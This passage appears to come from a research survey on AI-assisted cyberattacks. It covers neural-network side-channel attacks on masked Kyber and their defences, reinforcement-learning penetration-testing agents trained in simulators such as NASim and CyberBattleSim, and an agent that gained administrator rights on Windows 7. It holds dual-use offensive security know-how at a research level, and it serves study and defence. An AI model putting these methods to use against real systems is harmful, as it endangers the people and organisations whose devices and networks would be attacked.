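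A tool for engineers without side-channel expertise could also help attackers who lack it. The European certification rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, offer a way to break down this risk. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and by whether the attacker needs sample devices with known secrets. Under these rules, an expert can invent attacks or adapt them to a new target, while a "proficient" attacker can only adjust settings as a manual describes.

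GPAM lets a proficient attacker do some of the work that used to require an expert. The attacker no longer has to find the useful part of a trace or design a network for each chip, but still needs a copy of the target, an oscilloscope and months of recordings. Some of the analysis also still took expertise. The team had to understand each defence well enough to choose which intermediate values GPAM should predict, and the lattice attack needed selection rules that they don't expect to carry over directly to other targets.

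The experiments don't show how much a beginner could do with GPAM, because the specialists who built it ran them. The gap between the white-box and black-box results suggests that GPAM helps chip designers more than outsiders, since two of the three masked defences held when the attacker couldn't see the masks during training. That protection is weaker for a chip on general sale running a published program, because an attacker could modify the program on an identical chip to reveal the masks and train in the white-box setting.

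ENISA also separates the work of devising an attack from the work of repeating it, because it assumes the first attacker may pass on a step-by-step script. Such a script could include a trained network, so a second attacker with the same target wouldn't have to record any training traces. The networks Google released fit only its own test programs and a few public datasets, so they aren't a script for breaking into any product.

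GPAM is only one of several free tools. In *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension*, Meier, Valencia and colleagues (2026) released a package of many machine-learning attacks, which they described as easy to use. Gammell and Roy published trained networks partly so that other researchers could avoid the tuning. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, already has guidelines for testing chips against machine-learning attacks, so certifiers have reason to use the same methods.

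A year after GPAM's release, Picek (2025) still called tuning "extremely important" in *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* and listed real-world applicability among the field's open problems. Measurement is also a separate skill, and Cassiers and Momin point out that good recordings require special equipment, practice and a lot of time.

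## The 2022 attack on masked Kyber

The signatures in the GPAM tests depend on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, as do the usual methods two computers use to agree on a secret key over a public network. In July 2022, NIST chose Kyber as a quantum-resistant replacement for those key-agreement methods. It became a standard in 2024 under the name ML-KEM (Seals, Hodson and Reith, 2026). Later in 2022, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm used neural networks to attack masked versions of Kyber. They reported success against up to six shares in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*.

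### How Kyber works and where the program leaked

A device that uses Kyber keeps a list of numbers, *s*, secret and publishes a grid of random numbers, *A*, together with

*b* = *As* + *e*

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could work out *s* from *A* and *b* with school algebra. With them, and with 768 unknowns in the version that the KTH team attacked, nobody knows an efficient method, even for a quantum computer.

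To start a session, the other party picks 256 random bits, called the message, and encrypts them with the published numbers. Both sides calculate the session key from the message, so an eavesdropper who learns the message can read the session.

To detect tampering, the device encrypts the decrypted message again and compares the result with what it received. During this second encryption, it turns each message bit into a number, 0 for a 0 and 1,665 for a 1. The program under attack did this one bit at a time, handling either sixteen 0s or sixteen 1s depending on the bit. The two cases drew noticeably different amounts of power.

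The masked program leaked the bits of every share in the same way. With fifth-order masking, the message bit is 1 if an odd number of its six share bits are 1, so misreading just one of them gives the wrong message bit.

### Copy-paste and the success rates

No masked version of Kyber above the first order was publicly available, so the team extended a first-order version. They added shares only to the routine they planned to attack and ran the program on an ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor, on a board made for power measurements.

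Networks with random starting weights could learn to combine up to four shares, but rarely six. The "copy-paste" method instead starts from a network that already handles one fewer share. It copies the weights that locate the shares in the trace and duplicates one share's weights for the new share.

The team also exploited differences in how much each bit leaked. On the first-order version, the networks predicted the first bit of each byte correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, but the last bit only 90.7 per cent. The team could alter the encrypted message so that the device decrypted it to a rotated copy of the original, which moved the harder bits into easier positions. This took four traces per message. With one trace and no rotation, the chance of recovering a whole first-order message was only 0.13 per cent.

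| Masking order | Shares | Traces per message | Chance of recovering the whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 78.9% |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 68.6% |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 39.6% |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Fifth | 6 | 4 | 0.56% |
| Fifth | 6 | 12 | 54.5% |
| Fifth | 6 | 20 | 87.1% |

Even at the fifth order, the networks got about 98 per cent of individual bits right from four traces. But all 256 bits have to be right, and 0.98²⁵⁶ is only about 0.006. Repeating the measurements and taking a majority vote on each bit helped greatly. The device draws new masks every time, so a bit misread in one run is usually read correctly in the next. Dubrova and colleagues note that fresh masks, which are meant to make the attack harder, therefore make repetition more useful.

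Recovering a message reveals the key to one session. To get the long-term secret *s*, an attacker would have to recover the messages from a series of specially constructed ciphertexts. Methods for this already existed, but the success rates in the table are for single messages.

### What the attacker needs

In the attacks on AES, the labels came from a device whose key the attacker knew. Labels are easier to get with Kyber, because anyone can encrypt a message of their choice with the target's public key and send it to the target. The KTH team could therefore train on the target itself, without a copy of the device or any knowledge of the masks. Training on the target also avoids the problem of a network working on one chip but failing on another.

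The attacker still needs to measure the target's power use while it decrypts tens of thousands of messages. The team recorded 30,000 training traces for each masking order. In their conference talk *How We Broke a Fifth-Order Masked Kyber Implementation by Copy-Paste*, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner (2023) listed two assumptions: the device keeps the same key throughout, and it accepts ciphertexts chosen by the attacker.

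Both assumptions often fail. Web browsers generally use a Kyber key once and throw it away, according to Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), by an engineer at the internet company and two specialists in side-channel attacks. Some other uses need long-lived keys. According to the article, copy-paste also requires traces from versions of the program with fewer shares, and nobody is likely to sell a device that lets an attacker choose the number of shares.

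The attack belongs to the second stage of demonstration because it was carried out on a laboratory device. Cloudflare considered the test board somewhat comparable to a smart card but very different from a phone or server. An attacker who could attach an oscilloscope to a server would do better to connect it to the memory and read the data there.

### Three claims in one headline

In early 2023, SecurityWeek's *AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm* reported that Kyber "has been broken" and called the use of deep learning revolutionary. eeNews Europe's *AI power analysis breaks post-quantum security algorithm* made much the same claim. The Record's *A key post-quantum algorithm may be vulnerable to side-channel attacks* was more careful and referred to a specific implementation. The alarming headlines merged the claims that Kyber's mathematics had failed, that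 a program running Kyber leaked information, and that AI was decisive.

The paper does not support the claim about mathematics. Breaking an algorithm means defeating it using only public information, which would endanger every device that uses it, however carefully programmed. Belgian researchers did this in 2022 to SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour with decades-old mathematics. The KTH attack needs power measurements from a device running a particular program, and programmers can change that program without changing the standard.

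Dustin Moody, who led NIST's work on quantum-resistant cryptography, said that the result "does not 'break' Crystals-Kyber" and would not affect standardisation (O'Shea, *Moody*). He added that researchers have published side-channel attacks on almost every cryptographic algorithm. Kumar (2023), in *Keep Calm and Carry On*, likewise found that the attack had little bearing on the hardness of the underlying problem. In an evaluation for the Japanese government's cryptography programme, PQShield (2026) concluded that every version of ML-KEM met or exceeded its intended security level against the best known mathematical attacks. PQShield sells quantum-resistant products, so it has an interest in the standard, but its conclusion agrees with NIST's.

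The program did leak, but the weakness was already in the public first-order library before the team added more shares. Replying to Velvindron (2023) in *Attack on CRYSTALS-Kyber*, a thread on NIST's discussion forum, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen blamed "one very leaky encoding gadget" that handled the share bits one at a time. He expected that processing several bits together would make the attack much less effective, with almost no loss of speed. Cloudflare explained that researchers had identified the same weak pattern in 2016 and had warned about it for masked Kyber in 2020. Because the team had extended the leaky routine themselves, the experiment is better evidence against that routine than against fifth-order masking in general.

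The claim about AI is partly right. Schneier (2023), in *Side-Channel Attack against CRYSTALS-Kyber*, rejected the word "broken" but thought the machine learning made the work interesting. In KTH's own publicity, *Researchers found leak in cryptographic algorithm* (2023), Ngo went further and warned that AI-assisted analysis could "grant superpowers to a hacker". The paper does show that the copy-paste method trained networks where ordinary training had mostly failed. This is an improvement over other neural attacks, but the team did not test whether classical statistical methods could have exploited the same leak. Those methods might have done well, because the leak was so strong.

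### Later attacks with neural networks

Another masked version of Kyber, published in 2022, already processed many bits in parallel. Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova (2023) attacked it with deep learning and found new leaks in the step that converts between two kinds of masking. They recovered both session keys and long-term keys from versions with first-, second- and third-order masking, which shows that parallel processing doesn't protect a program if its other steps leak.

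Dedicated circuits are usually harder to attack than software because they do many things at once and their smaller transistors use less power. *A Side-Channel Attack on a Masked Hardware Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber*, by Ji and Dubrova, describes the first attack on a masked circuit for Kyber. Their network predicted whether neighbouring message bits differed. From one recording of a decryption, it was right only 61.5 per cent of the time, so its chance of recovering a whole message was almost zero. With 399 recordings of the same decryption, that chance rose to 99.7 per cent, or 94.8 per cent if the network had been trained on a different chip. The full circuit was too large for the team's chip, so they removed the parts that did not run at the same time as the step under attack.

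Shuffling the order of the message bits is another common defence. It removes a convenient source of training labels, because an attacker who knows the message can no longer tell which bit the chip is handling at each moment. The attacker has to train on another device instead. *Side-Channel and Fault Attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA* (Dubrova, 2025) described a neural attack on masked and shuffled Kyber that recovered the long-term key with at most 38,016 traces in ten trials. In a later experiment, briefly disturbing the chip's power supply made it skip the shuffling 89 per cent of the time.

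Using each key only once stops attacks that need many decryptions with the same key, but the device must then generate keys more often. Fouque, Marion and colleagues (2025) attacked key generation with a single power trace in *Avengers assemble! Supervised learning meets lattice reduction*. They combined deep learning with lattice reduction, which the lattice attack in the GPAM tests also used.

### Later attacks without them

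Several teams have broken masked Kyber with classical statistics. Most used correlation analysis, in which the attacker predicts how power use should vary from trace to trace for each possible value of a small part of the key, then keeps the value whose predictions fit the measurements best. The attacker doesn't need to train anything on a device whose secrets are known.

*Non-Profiled Higher-Order Side-Channel Attacks against Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Tosun, Oswald and Savaş, 2025) recovered the full long-term key this way on a Cortex-M4, the same type of processor as in the KTH experiments. The attack needed 2,200 traces against second-order masking and 14,500 against third-order. *Improving Correlation Power Analysis on Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber with Lattice Attack* (Kuo and Takayasu, 2026) cut the number of traces needed for a masked version from 7,000 to 400 by relying more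 on mathematics.

*A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768*, by Ledger Donjon, the security team of a cryptocurrency wallet company, describes an attack on the same library that the KTH team had extended, but on a different step. The team identified one number in the secret key after about 200 traces, assuming that the attacker already knows where the two shares leak and how to combine the leaks. The team used 100,000 traces to look for the leaks, and the obvious formula for combining the leaks failed.

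Some classical results come from simulation, the first stage of demonstration, rather than from a real chip. In *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation*, Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne (2026) reported a 95 per cent success rate in simulation with 75,000 very noisy traces.

These results show that masked Kyber can be broken without deep learning, but it is harder to say how much the networks add. The KTH attack needed at most 20 traces per message, far fewer than the classical attacks, but only after training on tens of thousands of traces, and it recovered a session key instead of the long-term key. The networks also reached fifth-order masking, while the correlation attacks stopped at third-order, but the networks were attacking a particularly leaky routine. Their clearest advantage is that they learn from examples how to combine the shares,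 which Ledger Donjon had to work out by hand.

A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same traces. Magazin and Abdellatif (2026), in *Open EM Side-Channel Dataset for ML-KEM (Kyber) Implementations*, made this easier by publishing 200,000 traces from each of three programs, including the masked library. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* had already shown that a network can find the key without a training device, but its target was the unprotected reference program.

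### Better defences and their price

Ji and Dubrova suggest limiting how often a device will decrypt the same ciphertext. The device has to allow a few repetitions in case of transmission errors, but their attack depends on hundreds, so it would fail. Ledger Donjon recommends combining masking with shuffling and random changes in timing, so that an attacker has to overcome all of them at once.

Designers are working on such combinations. *First-Order Masked Fine-Shuffling Implementation* (Ait Manssour, Ben El Haj Soulami and colleagues, 2026) adds shuffling to first-order masking. *A Framework for designing High-Order Side-Channel Protected Hardware Implementations of ML-KEM* (Camacho-Ruiz, Navarro-Torrero and Cabrera Aldaya, 2026) offers a way to build circuits with more shares.

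In SC Media's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks*, Moody estimated that protecting Kyber well would make it about twice as slow. The masked circuit that Ji and Dubrova attacked still leaked, even though it took twice as many clock cycles as the unprotected one and used 70 per cent more chip area.

In *How Strong is the FO-Calypse, Really?*, Balon, Cassiers and colleagues (2026) concluded that a high level of security on small processors such as the Cortex-M4 "will not be affordable". They measured leakage from the second encryption, which detects tampering. An attacker can send a specially made ciphertext and use this leakage to tell whether the device decrypted it to a particular message. Enough of these yes-or-no answers reveal the long-term key. On Cortex-M4 processors, the team could get accurate answers from about 50 runs even with seven shares, one more than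 in the KTH attack. Each extra share adds computation, which gives an attacker more to measure.

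## CyberBattleSim and NASim: attack agents trained in simulated networks

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than a real network could provide. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Queensland, Schwartz (2018) compared the speed of virtual machines and a simulator on a laptop. A scan between two virtual machines took about a quarter of a second, and an exploit, which uses a software flaw to gain access, took three to five seconds. Schwartz's simulator averaged at least 17,000 actions a second.

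Schwartz and the thesis supervisor, Hanna Kurniawati, released the simulator in 2019 as NASim (Network Attack Simulator). Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021. NASim is the more widely used of the two, according to *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a much faster successor to NASim.

### Machines, actions and rewards

A network in NASim consists of groups of machines, the connections between the groups, and firewalls that block some traffic. Each machine is little more than an address, a value and a list of the services it runs, such as file transfer or a website. The agent can scan a machine to learn which services it runs, or launch an exploit against one of them.

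For each exploit, the simulator checks that the agent can reach the machine, the machine runs the targeted service and the firewall lets the traffic through. It then draws a random number to decide whether the exploit works. The reward is the value of any newly captured machine minus a penalty for the action. If a machine is worth 10 points and an exploit has a 3-point penalty and works 80 per cent of the time, a success earns 7 points and a failure loses 3, for an average of 5.

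Microsoft's CyberBattleSim starts later in an attack, when the intruder already controls one machine and wants to spread to others. The agent can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine from there, or connect to another machine with a stolen password or other credentials. Each planted weakness has a condition under which it applies, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password or control of the machine. The agent gets a larger reward for capturing a database server than a test machine.

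### An attack as a decision process

Researchers often model an attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, the network is in a state *s*, which includes everything the attacker can't see. The agent takes an action *a*, and three functions determine what happens next:

- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the network moves to state *s*′.
- *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability that the agent then receives observation *o*, such as the result of a scan.
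- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent doesn't see the state, so it has to choose its actions based on what it has observed so far. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

With a discount factor, γ, of 0.95, a reward of 1 earned at step 5 is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, at the start. The same reward at step 12 is worth 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. The agent therefore prefers the shorter route unless the longer one leads to a reward at least 1.43 times as large. Subtracting reward for each action strengthens this preference. A real intruder might prefer a slower route that attracts less attention, but an agent will learn to do that only if the simulator penalises noisy actions.

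POMDPs are hard to solve for large networks, so Schwartz used a simpler model in which the agent sees the whole state. The state recorded the attacker's knowledge of which machines it could reach, which it had captured, and whether each service on each machine was present, absent or unknown. With 16 machines and five services, the services alone allow 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸. Schwartz also told the agent in advance which machines existed and how they connected, which an outside attacker would have to discover.

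The agents learned by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it moves this estimate part of the way towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where the second term is the discounted value of the best action available in the new state. For example, an exploit might cost 1 point and open up a position from which the agent expects to earn 9 more. With γ at 0.95, the estimate for that exploit moves towards −1 + 0.95 × 9, or 7.55. Over many attempts, the value of a distant machine spreads back along the route to it, which makes the early steps worth taking.

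The simplest version stores the estimates in a table. Deep Q-learning calculates them with a neural network, so what the agent learns in one state can help it in similar states.

### What the early agents achieved

Schwartz tested the agents on three 16-machine networks. Each agent had to capture two valuable machines within 500 actions. It gained 10 points for each of these machines and lost 1 point for each action. After two minutes of training, the deep Q-learning agent succeeded in all 30 test runs on each network.

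A program that chose actions at random also reached the target in 40, 53 and 97 per cent of its runs on the three networks, so reaching it was weak evidence of skill. The number of actions taken is better evidence. Judging by the scores, the trained agent needed only three or four actions in its best run on each network, while the random program needed at least 69.

Winning took at least three exploits, so a winning run of three actions included no scans. The agent had trained on the same network and had presumably memorised which exploits would work. Memorising exploits is an efficient way to score points, but it would be little use to someone attacking an unfamiliar network.

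The deep agent also performed poorly on larger problems, at least with training still limited to two minutes. Its success rate fell quickly on networks of more than 18 machines. When Schwartz varied the number of exploits on an 18-machine network, the agent did little better than the random program, while one of the table-based agents remained nearly perfect. Having more actions to choose from made the neural network slower to run, so the agent got less practice in the same time.

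Microsoft's first example was a small network that an attacker could capture in about 20 actions. People playing it for the first time averaged about 50, and a random agent took about 500 to reach the result Microsoft showed. On a similar test network, some learning methods, including Q-learning, gradually reached human level, while others still performed poorly after 50 attempts. The network never changed, so a person who played it repeatedly could also memorise the best sequence.

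Microsoft said CyberBattleSim's "highly abstract nature prohibits direct application to real-world systems". It presented this as both a limitation and a safeguard against misuse. An agent trained in the simulator chooses abstract actions such as "attack machine 4" and does not learn to write a working exploit.

### Unfamiliar networks

An agent that has learned general tactics should do well on a network it hasn't seen. Microsoft ran a mild test of this by training an agent on a network of size 4 and then moving it to one of size 10 with the same structure. The agent did very well.

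Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, criticised the common practice of testing agents on the network they trained on. They extended NASim so that agents could train on many randomly varied networks and be tested on different layouts. They then compared the usual kind of neural network, which had separate weights for each position in the list of machines, with one that applied the same weights to every machine. With separate weights, what an agent learned about the third machine didn't carry over to the twelfth.

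Both kinds did about equally well on the training layouts. On new layouts, the neural network with shared weights did better, whether the researchers moved it from small computer networks to larger ones or from larger to smaller. It had about 4,700 weights, compared with 77,000 for the usual kind.

Much smaller changes can also make an agent perform worse. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) used another simulator, NetSecGame, to build six copies of a small company network that differed only in their machines' network addresses. They trained agents on five copies and tested them on the sixth. Agents that relied on specific addresses did much worse on the new ones, even though the same attack would still have worked. This is a serious weakness because organisations routinely change addresses.

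Agents that described machines in more abstract terms coped better. Agents that used language models to choose actions had the highest success rate on the sixth network, but they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.

The learning method matters too. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) trained more than 4,000 agents in an extended version of NASim while searching for good settings. A method called A3C handled unseen rearrangements of three small scenarios, but deep Q-learning failed even on the versions it trained on. The best agent also needed fewer actions on average than an automated tool that followed a fixed decision tree. Most earlier studies had compared their agents only with random choices.

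NASimJax, the 2026 successor, tests agents on larger and more varied networks. It runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 80 times faster than NASim. The program generates a new, solvable network for each attempt, and the goal is the highest average reward across the whole range of networks.

Simon and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning methods for a billion steps, then tested them on 40-machine networks from the same random generator as the training networks. One agent solved only about 15 per cent of the test networks and the other about 37 per cent. The researchers concluded that neither had learned a meaningful policy.

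The baseline agents trained on a new random network in every attempt. Other training methods also returned to networks on which the agent seemed to have the most left to learn, and this improved results considerably. On 26-machine networks with many connections, agents with a memory averaged about 19 per cent success with the baseline training and more than 90 per cent with the other methods.

Agents trained on networks with few connections also did best on densely connected ones. In a sparse network, the attacker can often reach only some of the machines, so the agent gets some easier practice first. But the unfamiliar test networks differed from the training networks only in the density of connections. They had the same number of machines, and weaknesses were equally common, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would handle larger changes.

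### From one simulator to another

Simulators represent the same attack in different ways. One might list the services on each machine while another lists the stolen passwords, and an action in one may have no exact equivalent in the other. Moving an agent between simulators is a simple way to test whether it has learned anything beyond the conventions of the one it was trained in.

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained agents in the CyberWheel simulator and moved them to NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim without further training. They first did what they call feature engineering, writing rules by hand to translate each simulator's observations and actions into common stages of an attack, such as finding a machine or breaking into it.

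They then added a neural network that learned to make observations from the two simulators look alike. During training, a second network classified each observation by the simulator it came from, and the first learned to cause misclassifications.

The table shows how often the agents won.

| Method | CyberWheel (training) | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | not reported | 0.2% | 0% |
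| No alignment | 21.7% | 13.5% | not reported |
| Hand-built alignment | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Learned alignment added | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

The agent's success rate fell by 51.7 percentage points between CyberWheel and NetSecGame with hand-built alignment, and by 15.3 points with learned alignment. The drop was smaller because the agent with learned alignment did much worse in CyberWheel. In NetSecGame, it did slightly worse than the agent with hand-built alignment alone. Saika and colleagues nevertheless present the smaller drop as evidence that the learned version captured something common to both environments.

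The CyberBattleSim result is better evidence for learned alignment. The two simulators describe their networks so differently that the agent with hand-built alignment effectively did nothing, but the agent with learned alignment won every time. However, the test was only 20 attempts on a single chain-shaped network. The agent could still fail on a network with branching routes, which the researchers left to test in later work.

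### From simulated to virtual machines

An emulator runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, so exploits have to work. It is in effect a small cyber range, and an agent that succeeds there has reached the second stage of demonstration, while agents tested only in CyberBattleSim or NASim remain at the first.

Janisch and colleagues built an emulator for their version of NASim. It translates each action the agent chooses into commands that Metasploit, a standard penetration-testing toolkit, carries out. The emulator then converts the output back into the form the agent expects.

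One trained agent was tested on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. After 17 steps, it had broken into a protected machine and read the file that stood for sensitive data. Some connections and exploits failed for no obvious reason, but the agent recovered by repeating them. It had no memory, and a failed action left its observations unchanged, so it tended to choose the same action again. This simple design happened to help here, but it would waste steps if the action could never work.

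The run shows that a policy learned in simulation can direct real tools. Janisch and colleagues also say that it verifies the realism of their simulator, but one run is weak evidence for that. The agent had trained on the network's layout, and the researchers had installed software with weaknesses that matched its available exploits. In the simulator, an exploit can work whenever the right service is present, but on a real machine an update or a different configuration may have removed the weakness.

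The paper by Saika and colleagues also mentions emulated machines. It compares how often different agents used five types of action, such as scans and exploits, in winning runs, but it doesn't report how often a transferred agent broke into the machines. The two transferred agents had Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.087 and 0.085 from an agent made for the emulator, where 0 means the proportions of actions are identical.

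An agent could use the right proportions of scans and exploits in a useless order. Before translation, the original agent scored 0.111 although the paper lists no win for it, so an agent can get a fairly low score without succeeding. Saika and colleagues defer full results on emulated machines to later work and call direct emulation "an open challenge".

Most simulator-based research on defending agents also never tests them outside the simulator, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which did test simulator-trained agents on a network of virtual machines. Simon and colleagues leave open whether agents trained in NASimJax would work in an emulator or on a real company network.

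### Defenders who rarely react

Many of an attack agent's successes come from simulators with little or no active defense. CyberBattleSim includes a basic defender that detects intruders with a fixed probability and reinstalls infected machines. According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on another simulator, the original CyberBattleSim did not let a defending agent take its own actions. The simulators NASimEmu and NASimJax don't model an active defender.

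This omission favours the attacker. Microsoft noted that the random agent's many failed connections and wrong passwords should quickly set off alarms in a real company. Without alarms in the simulation, training doesn't teach an agent to avoid detection, and its success rate doesn't show whether it could.

*DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated defences to NASimEmu. Suspicious activity accumulates until the network isolates a machine, repairs it or monitors it more closely. Scans sometimes give false results, services become temporarily unavailable, and actions can time out. With the defences off, the researchers' own agent captured an average of 36 of the 39 valuable machines in one scenario.

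When the defences were on from the start of training, three ordinary designs lost points on average in all four scenarios. They incurred heavy penalties before they reached anything valuable, so they learned to give up early. When Hassan and colleagues introduced the defences gradually, all three earned positive average scores. The earlier failures therefore came partly from how the agents were trained, and don't prove that reinforcement learning can't cope with defenders.

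The simulated defences still let the agent see how close each machine is to raising an alarm, which is an important advantage because a criminal would usually have to guess. Hassan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that clients often share such information in an authorised test.

### Eleven pitfalls

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that were highly cited or appeared in leading conferences and journals. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 common problems. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8, counting partial cases.

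Eight of the problems can easily make an attack agent look more capable than it is. The percentages cover the whole field, including research on defence and malware.

| Pitfall | Share of papers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence not shown | 71% | Training may have stopped before the agent's behaviour became stable. |
| Variation not analysed | 67% | One lucky training run can look like a typical result. |
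| Hidden information ignored | 61% | The agent may fail when it has to act on incomplete knowledge. |
| Changing conditions ignored | 55% | Real networks and defenders change, while the simulated ones stay the same. |
| Source of gains unclear | 50% | Help built into the simulator can look like skill. |
| No good case for deep reinforcement learning | 44% | A simpler program might do just as well. |
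| Oversimplified environment | 41% | The test may leave out what makes a real attack difficult. |
| Unrealistic assumptions | 29% | The agent may need information or access that an attacker wouldn't have. |

The other three are incomplete descriptions of the task, errors in modelling it, and missing details about the agent's design and training.

Variation between training runs can hide a weak method. Suppose a method produces a successful agent in only 30 per cent of training runs. A researcher who trains ten agents has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one that works, and could report only that one. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or more, with a measure of how much the results vary.

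Random actions had a 97 per cent success rate in Schwartz's test. If a paper reported only that its trained agent won every time on that network, readers might credit the training with a result that came mostly from an easy task. A fair test gives a random program the same actions and information as the trained agent. It also gives both the same help, such as NASimJax's filter, which removes exploits that don't fit the target machine before the agent chooses.

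McFadden and colleagues measured some of these effects in their own experiments. In one, an agent searched test web applications for database weaknesses. After training only on applications that didn't filter suspicious input, it found 89 per cent of the weaknesses in similar applications but only 30 per cent in those with filters. Adding filtered applications to the training raised its success rate on them to only 41 per cent.

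Another experiment tested an agent that defended a simulated network, where the best possible score was 0. It averaged −17 when it moved before the attacker, as it had in training, and −73 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, so a policy that depends on turn order could fail outside the simulator, and an attack agent could learn such a policy too.

The review is weaker evidence about attack agents in particular, because only six of its 66 papers were about penetration testing and it doesn't report results for individual papers. Some of the pitfalls may be less common in penetration testing than in the field as a whole, where 59 per cent of papers tested their agents in sufficiently realistic environments. A pitfall also doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong.

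## The 2021 agent that gained administrator rights on Windows 7

An intruder who gets into a computer through an ordinary user's account can do only what that user can do. Privilege escalation means turning this limited access into higher-level permissions on the same machine, usually an administrator's. In *Automating Privilege Escalation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kujanpää, Victor and Ilin (2021) trained an agent to do this on Windows 7. They trained it in a simulator, as Schwartz and Microsoft had with their agents, but tested it on a virtual machine running the real operating system.

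### A new machine for every attempt

On a real virtual machine, even a perfect attack could take more than a minute, and the agent needed tens of thousands of attempts, each on a freshly configured machine. The researchers estimated that these attempts could take weeks. In their simulator, 50,000 attempts took less than two hours on one gaming graphics card.

The simulator modelled only the parts of Windows that matter for privilege escalation, such as files, permissions, user accounts and background programs. For each attempt it generated a new machine with one weakness, picked at random from twelve known kinds. It also added decoys, such as a background program that looked exploitable but had no special rights, so taking it over would gain nothing.

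The agent started each attempt knowing nothing about the machine. At each step it chose one of 38 actions that the researchers had designed. Some actions gathered information, and others prepared or carried out part of an attack. Many of the 38 were useful against several of the weaknesses. An attacker who already knew the weakness would need 3 to 10 actions, depending on which one it was.

The agent earned 1 point for success and nothing otherwise. Success meant making the user an administrator, obtaining an administrator's password, or replacing a program that would later run with higher rights. The third outcome is less useful because the attacker has to wait for an event such as a restart. The researchers tried giving only half a point for it, but the agent then had trouble learning what they wanted.

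The agent received no penalty for each action, but discounting (γ = 0.995) still rewarded speed. A reward given only for success works only if an untrained agent sometimes succeeds by luck. The untrained agent needed about 200 actions on average to succeed, and each attempt allowed up to 1,000, so it earned rewards from the beginning. If it had typed its own commands at random, it would almost never have succeeded.

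### How the agent learned

The learning method, advantage actor-critic, uses a neural network with two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for each of the 38 actions. The "critic" estimates *V*(*s*), the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s*. Training then compares what happened after an action with what the critic expected. In its simplest form, which looks only one step ahead, the difference is

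*A* = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

This difference is called the advantage. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.80 before the agent checks a setting and 0.90 afterwards, because the check revealed something useful. With no reward yet, the advantage is 0.995 × 0.90 − 0.80, or about 0.10. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

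A Windows machine can have dozens to thousands of background services, so the network applied the same weights to each service, like the network that performed best on new layouts in NASimEmu. It then chose its action based on the service it rated most promising. The network had fewer than 27,000 weights. After about 30,000 attempts, the average number of actions per attack had fallen from around 200 to just over 11.

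### Twelve out of twelve on the virtual machine

Without further training, the agent exploited all twelve weaknesses on the virtual machine. Kujanpää and colleagues compared how many actions it and several alternatives took.

| Attacker | Average number of actions |
|---|---|
| Attacker who already knows the weakness | 5.9 |
| Fixed rules written by an expert | 10.7 |
| Trained agent, always taking its most probable action | 12.0 |
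| Trained agent, picking actions according to their probabilities | 12.6 |
| Random actions | 173.0 |

The figures for random actions and for the agent that picked its actions by probability come from 1,000 runs in the simulator, because that many runs on the virtual machine would have taken too long.

Random actions often succeeded too, as in Schwartz's tests, so the fall from 173 actions to 12 is better evidence of the agent's skill than its perfect success rate. The expert's rules did slightly better than the agent, and the researchers treated those rules as close to the best possible policy.

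The agent needed fewer actions than the rules for four of the twelve weaknesses. Its largest advantage, 3 actions against 11, came from the order in which it searched. In every run the paper prints, the agent checks for that weakness first, so it finds that one immediately but wastes an action when the machine has a different one.

The agent also had little trouble when a machine had several weaknesses at the same time, which had never happened in training.

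The researchers helped the agent during the tests. Windows blocked ordinary users from running certain diagnostic commands over the remote connection, so the researchers ran those commands in a second session that already had elevated rights. They argued that a real intruder would connect differently and avoid the block. When an analysis tool missed one component, they wrote the correct result into the agent by hand. The target machine also needed a particular diagnostic tool installed.

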